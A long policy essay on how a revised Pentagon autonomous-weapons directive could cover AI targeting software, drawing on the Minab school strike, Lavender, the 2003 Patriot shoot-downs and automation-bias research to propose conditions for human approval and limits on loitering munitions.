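On an ordinary reading, a decision-support system is not a weapon system because it does not fire anything. The most prominent American example is the Maven Smart System, which was built for intelligence and targeting. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the deputy defense secretary made Maven a formal Pentagon programme in March 2026 and effectively made it the central system in the effort to connect the services' command networks.

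Other policies apply to this software, but they are weaker. Under the department's ethical principles for AI, personnel are to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase that resembles the human-judgment standard but doesn't mention the use of force. The responsible-AI tenets of 2021 also apply, but they were issued only as a memo. According to KJZZ, the federal audit of those tenets covered ten projects, including tools that identify targets and help with tactical decisions, and officials on six of the ten had identified risks in using them in operations.

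In his letter to the defense secretary, Gallego asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and by targeting recommendations, treating them as parts of one problem. The argument for the present boundary is that a recommendation isn't force and a person still decides. This is reasonable if the person examines the recommendation properly, which may not happen. But even a careful officer can judge only the targets the software presents.

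AI agents make the boundary harder to draw. An agent is a program that works towards a goal through several steps without asking for approval at each one. Suppose a commander tells an agent to stop supplies from crossing a river overnight, and it picks six targets, assigns a drone to each and sets the times. The agent has served as a decision-support system if the commander then approves every target, but if it sends the targets straight to the drones, the directive's categories no longer fit.

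The agent and the drones in this example clearly make up an autonomous weapon system together, but each drone by itself fits neither category. It isn't an autonomous weapon, because it can attack only the target it receives and cannot select one. It isn't a semi-autonomous weapon either, because that category requires an operator to have selected the target. The Department of Defense glossary defines an operator as a person, and no person selected the target here.

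CSIS would close this gap by defining an autonomous weapon system as "any agent", whether inside a munition or commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argues that the existing definition was always based on what a system does, and that command software will soon select and engage targets this way. Its case for a wider scope is more persuasive because CSIS doesn't want to slow the technology down; the same paper urges the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now.

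The CSIS definition would not cover every military agent whose actions can lead to death or destruction, although CSIS claims it would. It would cover the agent that sends its own orders to the drones, but not a program that plans routes for fuel trucks, which contributes to destruction without selecting targets. More importantly, it would miss a decision-support system in ordinary use, which only proposes targets for approval and cannot engage them without a person.

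### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's planners expect software to take on more of the work of targeting. Joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to fire at, so it covers the whole process and not only the weapon. Bloomberg reviewed the April 2026 revision, which is unclassified but unpublished, and the only public edition dates from 2018. According to the account NDTV carried, a new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with a future in which AI initiates them and people monitor it.

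To "initiate" an action could mean opening a file on a possible target, sending a drone for a second look or launching a missile. Of these, the 2023 directive would clearly cover only the launch. The rest of the doctrine is more cautious than that chapter. It warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but, according to Bloomberg, doesn't introduce any. The reissued directive would be an obvious place for such guidelines, but if it still covers only weapons, they would not apply to most of the process the doctrine describes.

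The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human stays in the loop and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the reply describes the present and the chapter describes a possible future. But the reply's accuracy depends on what "select" means. The directive's glossary defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", and doesn't specify that a person must do it. By this definition, a program that identifies a launcher and puts it on a strike list has arguably selected it, even if an officer approves it later. The Pentagon official presumably meant the final choice. A redraft could avoid the confusion by using "nominate" for the software's proposal and "approve" for the person's decision.

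### When a chosen group scatters

Extending the standard to more software would not settle how long a person's selection of a target remains valid. In Just Security's example, a drone swarm is sent to attack a tank formation, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. Under the present definitions, the swarm is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon only if the operator's selection still covers each tank it attacks.

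At an assumed 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres (π × 10²). After 40 minutes, the area is four times as large. When a drone finds a tank in that circle, it has to determine whether the tank belonged to the original formation. Unless a sensor has followed the tank, the drone may have little evidence except that it looks like the right model, and the glossary expressly states that a model of tank is not a specific target group.

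The best argument that the commander's selection still holds is that she chose those tanks, and they are still enemy tanks. A pilot with the same orders might well hunt them down one at a time, but the pilot could also see where each one had gone. If the commander approved an attack on a column in an open field, she weighed the likely harm to civilians around that field. Her assessment no longer applies once a tank has parked against an occupied farmhouse, even if nobody doubts which tank it is. Just Security suggests that a search for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and finds it unclear whether the commander would be responsible for any unlawful attacks that followed.

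The glossary's rule for missiles that lock on after launch also counts against the swarm. The tanks have had 20 minutes to drive away, so tactics can hardly keep other targets out of the drones' view. A clearer definition of "specific target group" could settle the case in at least three ways.

*Track each member.* "A specific target group is a set of objects that an operator selected together. An object remains in the group only while sensors have tracked it continuously since its selection." This keeps the link to particular tanks. But a tank can escape by driving under trees for a minute, and tracking a dozen tanks takes aircraft and radio links that the enemy will try to disrupt.

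The standard could require the group to stay together: "If the group disperses, the selection lapses and an operator must select again." This gives the operator a chance to notice the farmhouse. But the enemy could halt the attack by spreading out, and a drone that has lost its radio link would have to abort the attack. Drafters would also have to decide how far apart the tanks must be to count as dispersed.

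The standard could allow a type within an area: "A specific target group may consist of all objects of a stated type within a stated area and period." The swarm could then work without a radio link, but this abandons the rule that a type is not a group. A Harpy with a region to search, a library of enemy radars and a few hours to fly would come close to counting as semi-autonomous.

The definitions can permit different attacks. Suppose the formation had 12 tanks, sensors have kept track of four of them, and two tanks from another unit are in the same area. The swarm could attack four tanks under the tracking definition, all 14 under the type-and-area definition, and none under the definition that requires the formation to stay together, until an operator selects again.

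Under either of the two narrower definitions, the Pentagon could still approve the swarm for the wider hunt as an autonomous weapon, after senior review and with limits on where and for how long it may search. The main drawback of a narrow definition is therefore an extra review before fielding, which seems worth accepting to get the tracking definition. That definition would still need a second sentence requiring the drones to return the decision to the commander, or break off, when a tracked tank moves somewhere that could change that decision.

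### What a weapon can do and what its users allow

A weapon's category may also depend on whether officials classify it by its capability or its authorized use. These match for the Harpy, which has been able to find and attack radars by itself since the early 1990s and is used for that purpose. They differ for the Altius, whose software can do more than its operators reportedly let it do. The Altius would be autonomous by its capability but semi-autonomous by its authorized use.

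The 2023 directive tries to deal with this by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". Scharre takes this to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode must be reviewed, and gives the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air-defence systems as examples of weapons with several modes. On his reading, the rule would cover an Altius with such a mode even if every unit left the mode switched off. But officials could use the word "intended" to get around the rule, by acknowledging that the software has the mode while insisting that nobody means to use it.

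A later change of plan should lead to a review, but outsiders have few ways to check whether it does. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as mostly unwilling to say how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

Outside observers have difficulty establishing how a foreign military uses its weapons. Russia deployed the V2U attack drone in February 2025. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* relays a Ukrainian military intelligence report that the V2U identifies and selects targets with image-recognition software on an onboard computer. CSIS is inconsistent about how autonomous Russia's systems are. In one passage it claims that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. In another it claims that Russia is already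 fielding fully autonomous systems. Investigators who recover a drone can examine its computer to learn what the weapon could do, but they can't recover the orders its crew received, so they learn less about how it was used.

The dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, is about how it was used. As Just Security recounts, a 2021 United Nations report on the Libyan civil war described its potential use against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to the operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions. The lack of a data link means that nobody could intervene at the end, but it doesn't settle whether a person chose the target earlier. Some versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could lose contact with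 the operator and still pursue a target that a person had selected.

A Russian strike on a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 raises the question of what counts as the target. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and other summaries of a *New York Times* investigation treated the drone as fully autonomous. According to The Insider's more specific account of the same investigation, operators directed the drone towards that station, and its software chose a target on the final stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognize propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, killing three people.

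If the target was the station, the operators selected it and the software only aimed, but if it was a propane tank, the software selected it. The American glossary doesn't specify how precisely an operator must identify a target, and a loose requirement would erase the distinction between the categories. If officers can select "the gas station," they could later select "the industrial district," and a drone that chose every building it hit there would still count as semi-autonomous.

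If the standard classifies weapons by capability, testers can check what a weapon can do before anyone uses it, and no later order will change the result. However, the standard will also cover weapons that can select targets even if their users always make that choice, and these will become more common as recognition software gets cheaper. Classifying by authorized use excludes these weapons and reflects how soldiers use their weapons in practice. But a commander can change a weapon's category with one order, which the public may never see.

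Classifying by function means asking which person or machine chose the target, approved it and fired in a particular attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes this approach, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. Its definition of an autonomous weapon closely resembles the Pentagon's. Using AI only for navigation or intelligence analysis doesn't necessarily make a weapon autonomous. A functional test can cover decisions made in software outside the weapon. It is less useful to an official who has to decide on a review before the weapon has been used, and the Kargu-2 dispute shows how hard the test is to apply after an attack without good records.

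The reissued directive could use different tests for different purposes. Capability is the best basis for deciding which weapons need senior review, since the review comes before use. The human-judgment standard concerns what people do, so function is the best basis for deciding where it applies. Approval could then be conditional on authorized use, so that an Altius approved for use with operators choosing every target would need a new approval before it could choose its own targets.

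### Wording for a target that software nominates

The case most likely to escape the present text is also an ordinary one, in which software nominates a target and a person approves it. A drafter could cover it with two sentences:

"This directive applies to any system, armed or unarmed, that singles out, scores or ranks particular people, objects or places, when a person or another system uses its output to choose targets for attack. Anyone who approves such a target exercises judgment over the use of force, whatever weapon is used."

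Under the first sentence, coverage depends on how people use the output, not on how the developer describes the product. Suppose a program gives every phone in a city a score for its owner's likely links to an armed group. Even if its maker called this intelligence analysis, the directive would apply once an officer put every phone with a score above 90 on a target list. A program that counts tanks for a weekly estimate would not be covered until someone used its output to build a strike list. Ordinary maps and weather forecasts would not be covered either. A map that highlights clusters of radio signals is a harder case, and the department would need to publish examples of that kind.

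With the words "whatever weapon," a strike would no longer fall outside the directive just because it uses ordinary artillery shells. Drafters would also have to amend the exclusions for unarmed platforms and for systems that aren't weapons, or the text would contradict itself. Covering the agent that sends targets straight to drones requires a third sentence: "Software that selects a target and sends it to a weapon without a person's approval forms, together with that weapon, an autonomous weapon system."

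The approving officer must already obey the law of armed conflict, but applying the directive to targeting software would also give duties to the people who build it. The directive requires weapon developers to provide clear feedback on a system's status and to use data sources that the relevant personnel can audit. If targeting software had to meet the same requirements, the officer would have a better chance of finding out that a label was based on an old photograph.

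A wide scope would also cover software that protects civilians. Some targeting experts quoted in the Bloomberg story hope automated checks against public sources such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. The proposed wording would cover such a checker because it helps to choose targets. Heavy paperwork could then delay a tool that might spot a school on a strike list. But exempting the checker would be risky, because an officer may treat the lack of a warning as evidence that a building is safe to attack.

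The better solution is to apply the standard more widely than senior review. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and its top officials could not examine every one that involves targeting without causing long delays or approving most of them unread. The standard could require human judgment, testing and record-keeping for every system it covers, while senior review would be required only for systems that can select and attack a target without a person's approval.

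## Setting minimum conditions for human approval of targets

If the standard covers software that nominates targets, it will most often apply to an officer at a screen who accepts or refuses what the software proposes. Nothing happens without her approval, but that approval protects nobody if she has five seconds to give it, or if everything she can check comes from the same record that caused the software's error.

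### Attention per decision

The average time a team can give each target is a matter of arithmetic:

attention per decision = (reviewers × hours × 3,600 × share of time spent reviewing) ÷ decisions

Reviewers spend only part of a shift reviewing, because they also attend briefings, write reports, eat and wait for files to load. In an invented example, 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift a day and spend 60 per cent of it reviewing. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, they have 20 × 12 × 3,600 × 0.6 = 518,400 seconds of review time a day between them.

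| Decisions in a day | Average time for each |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 518 seconds, or nearly nine minutes |
| 10,000 | 52 seconds |
| 100,000 | 5 seconds |

A trained reviewer with nine minutes could open a recent image, compare it with an older one and read the analysts' notes. With 52 seconds she could read a summary, and with five seconds she could do little more than find the approval button.

Hard cases also need more time than the average allows. If 100 of the 1,000 targets need half an hour each, they take 180,000 seconds, and the other 900 get about six minutes apiece. If the same share of 10,000 targets were hard, those alone would need more than three times the review time the team has. Putting a second reviewer on every target halves all the figures in the table. Refusals take time as well, so a program that proposes many poor targets leaves less time for reviewing the good ones.

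The formula gives a ceiling. A reviewer with nine minutes may still spend eight of them thinking about something else.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

Central Command's figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war is the best official measure of a real campaign's pace. It averages about one target every 86 seconds, but that doesn't measure how long officers reviewed each target, because they could have approved many of them well before the first launch. In the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, the transcript of a Pentagon briefing held about 57 hours into the war, General Dan Caine, the chairman, described months and in some cases years of planning against these targets, and spoke of hundreds that were "pre-planned".

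The later pace also does not prove that reviewers were short of time. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April, or roughly 340 a day over 38 days. The hypothetical team of 20 could have spent about 25 minutes on each.

*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times that relies on unnamed officials, reports that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault cut the time for finalizing targets. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Before this attack, the officials said, the Maven Smart System condensed much of that work into several minutes.

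It is less clear how much of the target selection was done by software. *The Washington Post* reported in March that Maven was generating and ranking targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. NOTUS writes that Anthropic's language model Claude "reportedly" helped orchestrate the first day's 1,000 attacks. That claim is unconfirmed, and "orchestrate" could cover anything from summarizing reports to picking buildings. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. These statements could all be true, because a person can have final authority over a list of targets that she did not help draw up.

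### The school at Minab

The girls' school that American records mislabelled as a military facility was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Missiles destroyed it on 28 February, the first day of the campaign. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* notes that Iranian state media gave a total of 168 and that there is no final count.

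A preliminary military review reportedly concluded by early March that American forces were probably responsible. The government has never publicly accepted this, and in July Trump doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened. The Pentagon had not released its full investigation by mid-October, when The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the elections. Almost everything the public knows about how the decision was made therefore comes from anonymous sources.

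The account of the data is the strongest part, because outsiders can check some of it. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Commercial satellite images indicate that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official targeting database. Analysts looked at the building several more times in the following years, but none corrected the database.

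There were also fewer people to catch the error. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. These teams map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave them out of planning and operations. Their reviews had become routine in recent years, but no rule required them. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

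The site went into Maven with its old military label and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Investigators found that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its deficiencies, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and that the function has already caught some anomalies.

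As The New Indian Express points out, none of this establishes that an AI system decided to attack a school. According to the officials, people made the original mistake, the software carried it forward, and other people relied on the software for a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform. An officer could make that last mistake even with a perfectly accurate program if she were wrong about what it had checked.

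United Nations investigators went further in September. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, and that the United States had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Their report isn't legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it. The investigators say the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it properly, whereas the officials describe a building that had carried the wrong label for years. Both accounts may be right. The difference matters to a drafter because a recent photograph would expose the old label but do little to test a tip about where one man was that morning.

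### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli military had relied heavily in Gaza on target lists from an AI system called Lavender. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to his report, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, and officers sometimes approved a target after about 20 seconds.

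Israel's military disputes much of this. According to The Cove, the military acknowledged that Lavender exists but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it". It called the published figures baseless. Both sides therefore agree that the system existed and that intelligence staff used it. The error rate, the number of people marked and the time per approval remain allegations.

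If all three figures were right, reviewing the whole list would have taken about 206 hours, and about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. Spending five minutes on each person would have taken about 3,080 hours, or 43 days for ten reviewers working the hypothetical shifts above. That is a lot of labour, but an army could supply it. If the figures are wrong, Israel could rebut them most convincingly with records of how long its officers spent on each review and how often they refused approval. The Cove similarly argues that the procedure was adequate by Israel's own account, but that nobody outside can verify this.

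### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it noticed the event about 59 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the gauges plainly contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the aid roughly two-thirds of the time.

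Minab, as the officials describe it, resembles the first of these errors. The staff were apparently waiting for an alert that did not come, and they took its absence as reassurance.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving an answer, some participants received advice attributed to a human analyst or to an AI and could change their minds. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and whether the adviser was described as highly competent also affected how far people deferred.

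That pattern is a problem for the armed services, because a short familiarization course is likely to produce people who know a little. A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues suggests that even a longer course does not solve it. They gave 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of AI training, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model, which the doctors were free to ignore. Half the doctors received sound advice throughout, and the others received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent.

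None of these experiments had trained officers review a real target list, and students and survey respondents have less at stake. An officer might be more careful because a mistake could kill someone, or less careful because she is tired and her commander is waiting. The studies are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it would be in a targeting cell.

People also make this kind of mistake without machines. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting a machine make the decision. His case suggests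 that agreement among sources can mislead as badly as one overconfident program. The snipers and gunners both saw movement, which showed that someone was there but not who it was.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can classify incoming objects and recommend or carry out an engagement. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The electronic signal that should have identified the jet as friendly did not get through. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The ministry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado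 as its flight path changed.

Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software.

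The board also pointed out that the sky had been crowded with friendly aircraft, which flew about 4,000 sorties for every Iraqi ballistic missile. If the system had mistaken even one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, false alarms would have been as common as real missiles, and a crew that trusted every warning would have been wrong half the time.

The crew that shot down the Tornado included someone with the authority not to fire, but they had no other source of information and no reason to doubt the one they had. They also believed that they might die if they waited, and any rule setting a minimum time for approval has to allow for that.

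### Time and workload

A drafter could begin with these two sentences: "No one may approve a target nominated by software until its file has been the only one open on their screen for five minutes. No reviewer may decide on more than seven targets an hour, including those they refuse." The numbers are placeholders. Seven five-minute reviews take 35 minutes of each hour, close to the 60 per cent assumed earlier.

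Under this cap, a reviewer on a 12-hour shift can decide on 84 targets. A force needs 12 reviewers for 1,000 proposals a day, 120 for 10,000 and nearly 1,200 for 100,000. A commander whose software proposes ten times as many targets must find ten times as many reviewers or not act on most of the proposals. Unlike the phrase "appropriate levels", the text therefore makes clear what happens when the number of proposals rises.

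A reviewer can easily defeat the minimum time by opening a file, ignoring it and approving the target after exactly 300 seconds. Allowing only one file to be open at a time at least stops her from doing this with 20 files at once. If the cap counted only approvals, a reviewer could approve seven targets and refuse 60 in the same hour, spending about half a minute on each refusal. The text must also tie each approval to a single object or a specific target group, or officers could avoid the cap by approving whole districts. They could also easily come to treat the maximum of seven as a quota.

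Officers will sometimes need to approve a target in less than five minutes, for example when a missile launcher is about to fire on a town. The text could let an officer approve sooner when delay would probably lead to deaths, provided she records the reason. The Patriot crew would have claimed this exception in good faith and been wrong, so commanders should count how often officers use it. The minimum is working if urgent approvals make up 2 per cent of the total, but if they make up 60 per cent, officers no longer have time to review individual targets and the force needs limits set before the shift begins.

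For a planned campaign, reviewing targets would take little time compared with the months or years of planning. If two reviewers each spent five minutes on every target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours in total, or a little over four weeks' work for one person. Maven had also just cut hours from the staff's preparation, and they could have spent some of that time checking.

### Evidence from outside the software

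If the Minab file contained only the old label, more time reviewing it might not have saved the school. The condition most relevant to that strike is this: "The approver must confirm what the target is from at least one observation that the software did not use or interpret, and must know the date of that observation." The Cove proposes a similar check in a five-question script for legal officers, where the first question is whether the target is lawful on evidence held "independent of the AI".

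The value of a second source depends on how independent it is of the first. As an illustration, if two sources are each wrong about 5 per cent of targets and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same target 0.25 per cent of the time. If the second source copied its label from the first, both will be wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the reviewer may feel more confident even though the second source added no information.

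The American targeting database MIDB, which dates from the 1980s, holds both the target lists and the no-strike lists of protected sites, according to the Los Angeles Times. An officer who checks a target against the no-strike list may therefore think she has a second opinion when she has consulted the same database twice. The April 2026 targeting doctrine suggests that AI could corroborate target data by comparing several platforms, NDTV reports. This would help if each platform had observed the site itself rather than copying an existing label.

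Maven draws on more than 150 data inputs, so a reviewer may struggle to find information it hasn't already used. A fallback would be to show her the raw image first, without the software's label, and have her record what she thinks it is. Horowitz and Kahn's participants similarly answered before seeing any advice. A reviewer who has already written "school?" is harder to persuade that the building is a "naval facility" than one who sees that label first.

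The date attached to target information has to be the day someone observed the target, because a ten-year-old label copied into a new system will look current. Even a recent image can show a playground but not who is meeting in a basement. When a target is valid only if a particular person is present, the standard would need to require recent evidence about that person.

A second approver can also help. The Cove suggests requiring one for AI-recommended strikes above a set risk of civilian harm, or when the recommendation comes from an ally. This fails if the second officer can see that the first has approved, because she then has a colleague's approval as well as the AI's recommendation as reasons to defer. She should decide before she learns the first officer's decision. She also needs access to evidence from other sources, or she will make the same mistake as the first officer even when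 she decides separately.

Target vetting, an "optional process" under current doctrine, could also become mandatory. It takes place after a command has assembled its target list, when officials examine new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable," and Central Command reportedly did vet targets before the Iran operation. If the Minab site was among them, the vetting failed. Requiring vetting would be worthwhile, but the rule would have to specify which new imagery someone must examine.

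### The power to refuse

An approver who cannot refuse a target is only recording someone else's decision. The text could provide that "a reviewer may refuse or return any target without penalty, and only a named senior officer may overrule the refusal, in writing and with reasons." Without the limit on who may overrule, staff could send the target to a more agreeable colleague. The refusal must also stay attached to the target, so that the software cannot propose the same target again as if it were new.

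Pressure can undermine this condition even if no one violates it. At the Pentagon briefing, Caine read out the president's final order, which approved the operation and added "No aborts." That phrase probably referred to the operation as a whole, but a captain who had heard it might hesitate to hold up a target that her superiors wanted hit on the first day. If her performance report also lists how many targets she processed, the promise of no penalty gives her little protection.

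A reviewer who fears blame may refuse any doubtful target, and soldiers may die because nobody attacked the battery that was shelling them. Commanders therefore need to examine refusals as well as approvals. If a team approves 99.9 per cent of the software's proposals, commanders can't tell from that rate alone whether the software is excellent or the team has stopped reading the proposals.

People can also refuse a strike only if someone asks for their approval. The remaining member of Central Command's civilian-harm team had no chance to object to the Minab strike, because nobody on the team saw the target. A rule on refusal should list whose approval a strike needs and forbid commanders from shortening the list just because a post is empty.

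### Planted false targets

Testers can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting target proposals they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does this by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Suppose testers plant 50 false proposals among 1,000 real ones, and the reviewers reject 40 of the 50. If 10 of the real proposals are also wrong, and just as hard to spot, about two of them will get through.

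Planting errors may improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search simulated baggage for tools. They missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one bag in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything search less carefully, and reviewers of a very accurate targeting program would seldom find an error. Planted errors would give them more to find, but the measured catch rate would overstate the team's performance if the planting stopped.

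The planted files should contain realistic errors that are hard to spot. A hospital with a red cross on the roof tests very little. A better test would copy what happened at Minab, with a tidy file, an unqualified military label and a new wall visible only in the latest image. Testers should change the files often, because reviewers will learn to recognize them and tell each other. They must also count how many sound targets the team refuses, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

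Putting false targets into a system connected to real missiles is dangerous. The software must block a planted target from ever reaching a weapon, even after a reviewer approves it, and testers should prove that the block works before wartime use. A more cautious force could run the test on a copy of the queue, but reviewers would then know that nothing is at stake. The number of planted targets needed for a reliable result is a statistical question that should be addressed as part of testing the whole system.

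### Whether fixed times are arbitrary

Critics of a five-minute rule can fairly ask why it shouldn't be four or six minutes, or why it shouldn't vary by target, with one minute for a lone radar in the desert and an hour for a workshop under a block of flats.

Instead of guessing the minimum review time, the department can use planted targets to measure how many errors reviewers catch at different speeds. Suppose a trial, with invented results, finds that they catch 55 per cent in 30 seconds, 75 per cent in two minutes, 88 per cent in five and 89 per cent in ten. Five minutes would then be a sensible minimum, because reviewers catch considerably more errors in five minutes than in two, but almost no more in ten. Another trial might justify one minute for the radar and 20 for the workshop. Officials would still have to judge how many errors to tolerate, but they would do so openly and with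 evidence.

The complaint about gaming is stronger. Some reviewers will wait out the clock, and some who used to take ten minutes will decide that five is now enough. The shorter reviews are a real drawback, but they worry me less than they might because the cap and the planted targets would reveal a falling catch rate. If a reviewer waits out the clock and approves 84 targets in a shift, each at 301 seconds, her supervisor can see the pattern in the log and check how she did on the planted files. Under the present text, five-second approvals also leave a record, but nobody can point to a requirement the reviewer has broken.

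A minimum review time should be combined with other conditions, and it isn't the most valuable of them. On the evidence available, requiring someone to look at a recent image would have done more for the children at Minab than any amount of extra time with the old file. The minimum is still worth having because it forces a commander to notice when there are too many targets for the reviewers to examine. Twenty reviewers cannot give 100,000 targets five minutes each, and a commander bound by the rule could not claim that they had.

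## Setting limits when humans decide in advance

A commander cannot review a target before launch if the weapon will only find it three hours later. The crew of a Harpy, a drone that hunts enemy radars, has to make its decisions before take-off and can apply them in flight only through preset limits on what the drone may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Whether this counts as human judgment depends largely on whether the person who set the limits understood which attacks they would allow.

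The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended in 2021 that states restrict the target types, duration, area and scale of use of autonomous weapons. It also suggested confining them to situations without civilians and ensuring that people can supervise them, step in and switch them off. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) restated the main limits and called for bans on weapons with unpredictable effects and on weapons that target people. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, these proposals are consistent with how armed forces already use such weapons. If so, the limits would constrain those forces little today, but more as weapons become able to search wider areas for longer.

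### What a commander has to know

An order may limit a weapon to "air-defence radars", but the weapon compares signals with a stored pattern, which the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* calls a "target profile". A commander therefore has to know what the profile contains and what else in the area would match it, such as a civilian radar with a similar signal.

She also needs to know whether a match could stop being a lawful target. Tanks and warships are military objectives by nature, while other objects become targets only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in purely civilian use before the strike. A weapon searching for that bus would still identify it as a target. The ICRC therefore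 wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, which are much less likely to change status during a flight. In the same paper, the ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could target people in realistic combat without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. For example, a target profile based on a man's outline could not distinguish a soldier taking aim from one bleeding to death beside his rifle.

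To limit a weapon by area, the commander has to know what is inside the boundary and how accurately the weapon can stay there. Suppose she approves a square 10 kilometres on each side, and jamming can push the weapon's navigation off by 500 metres. The weapon could then reach a strip of about 21 square kilometres outside the square. Someone has to check that strip for villages and friendly troops too, or set the weapon's boundary 500 metres inside the approved square.

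The right duration depends on how fast the facts change. In another invented case, a weapon searches for military lorries in an area that contains four similar civilian lorries at launch, and six more drive in every hour. It mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian lorries it detects for targets. In half an hour it will detect seven, which gives an expected 0.07 mistaken attacks. In six hours it will detect 40, which gives 0.4, even though its error rate has not changed.

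To cap the number of engagements, the commander needs to know how much military advantage each attack would add. If destroying four radars opens a path for her aircraft, destroying a fifth may add little, and harm to civilians that was proportionate for the first attack could be excessive for the last. The weapon can't weigh that harm against the advantage by counting radars, so she has to do it beforehand and either limit the weapon to four radars or require a new decision before it attacks a fifth.

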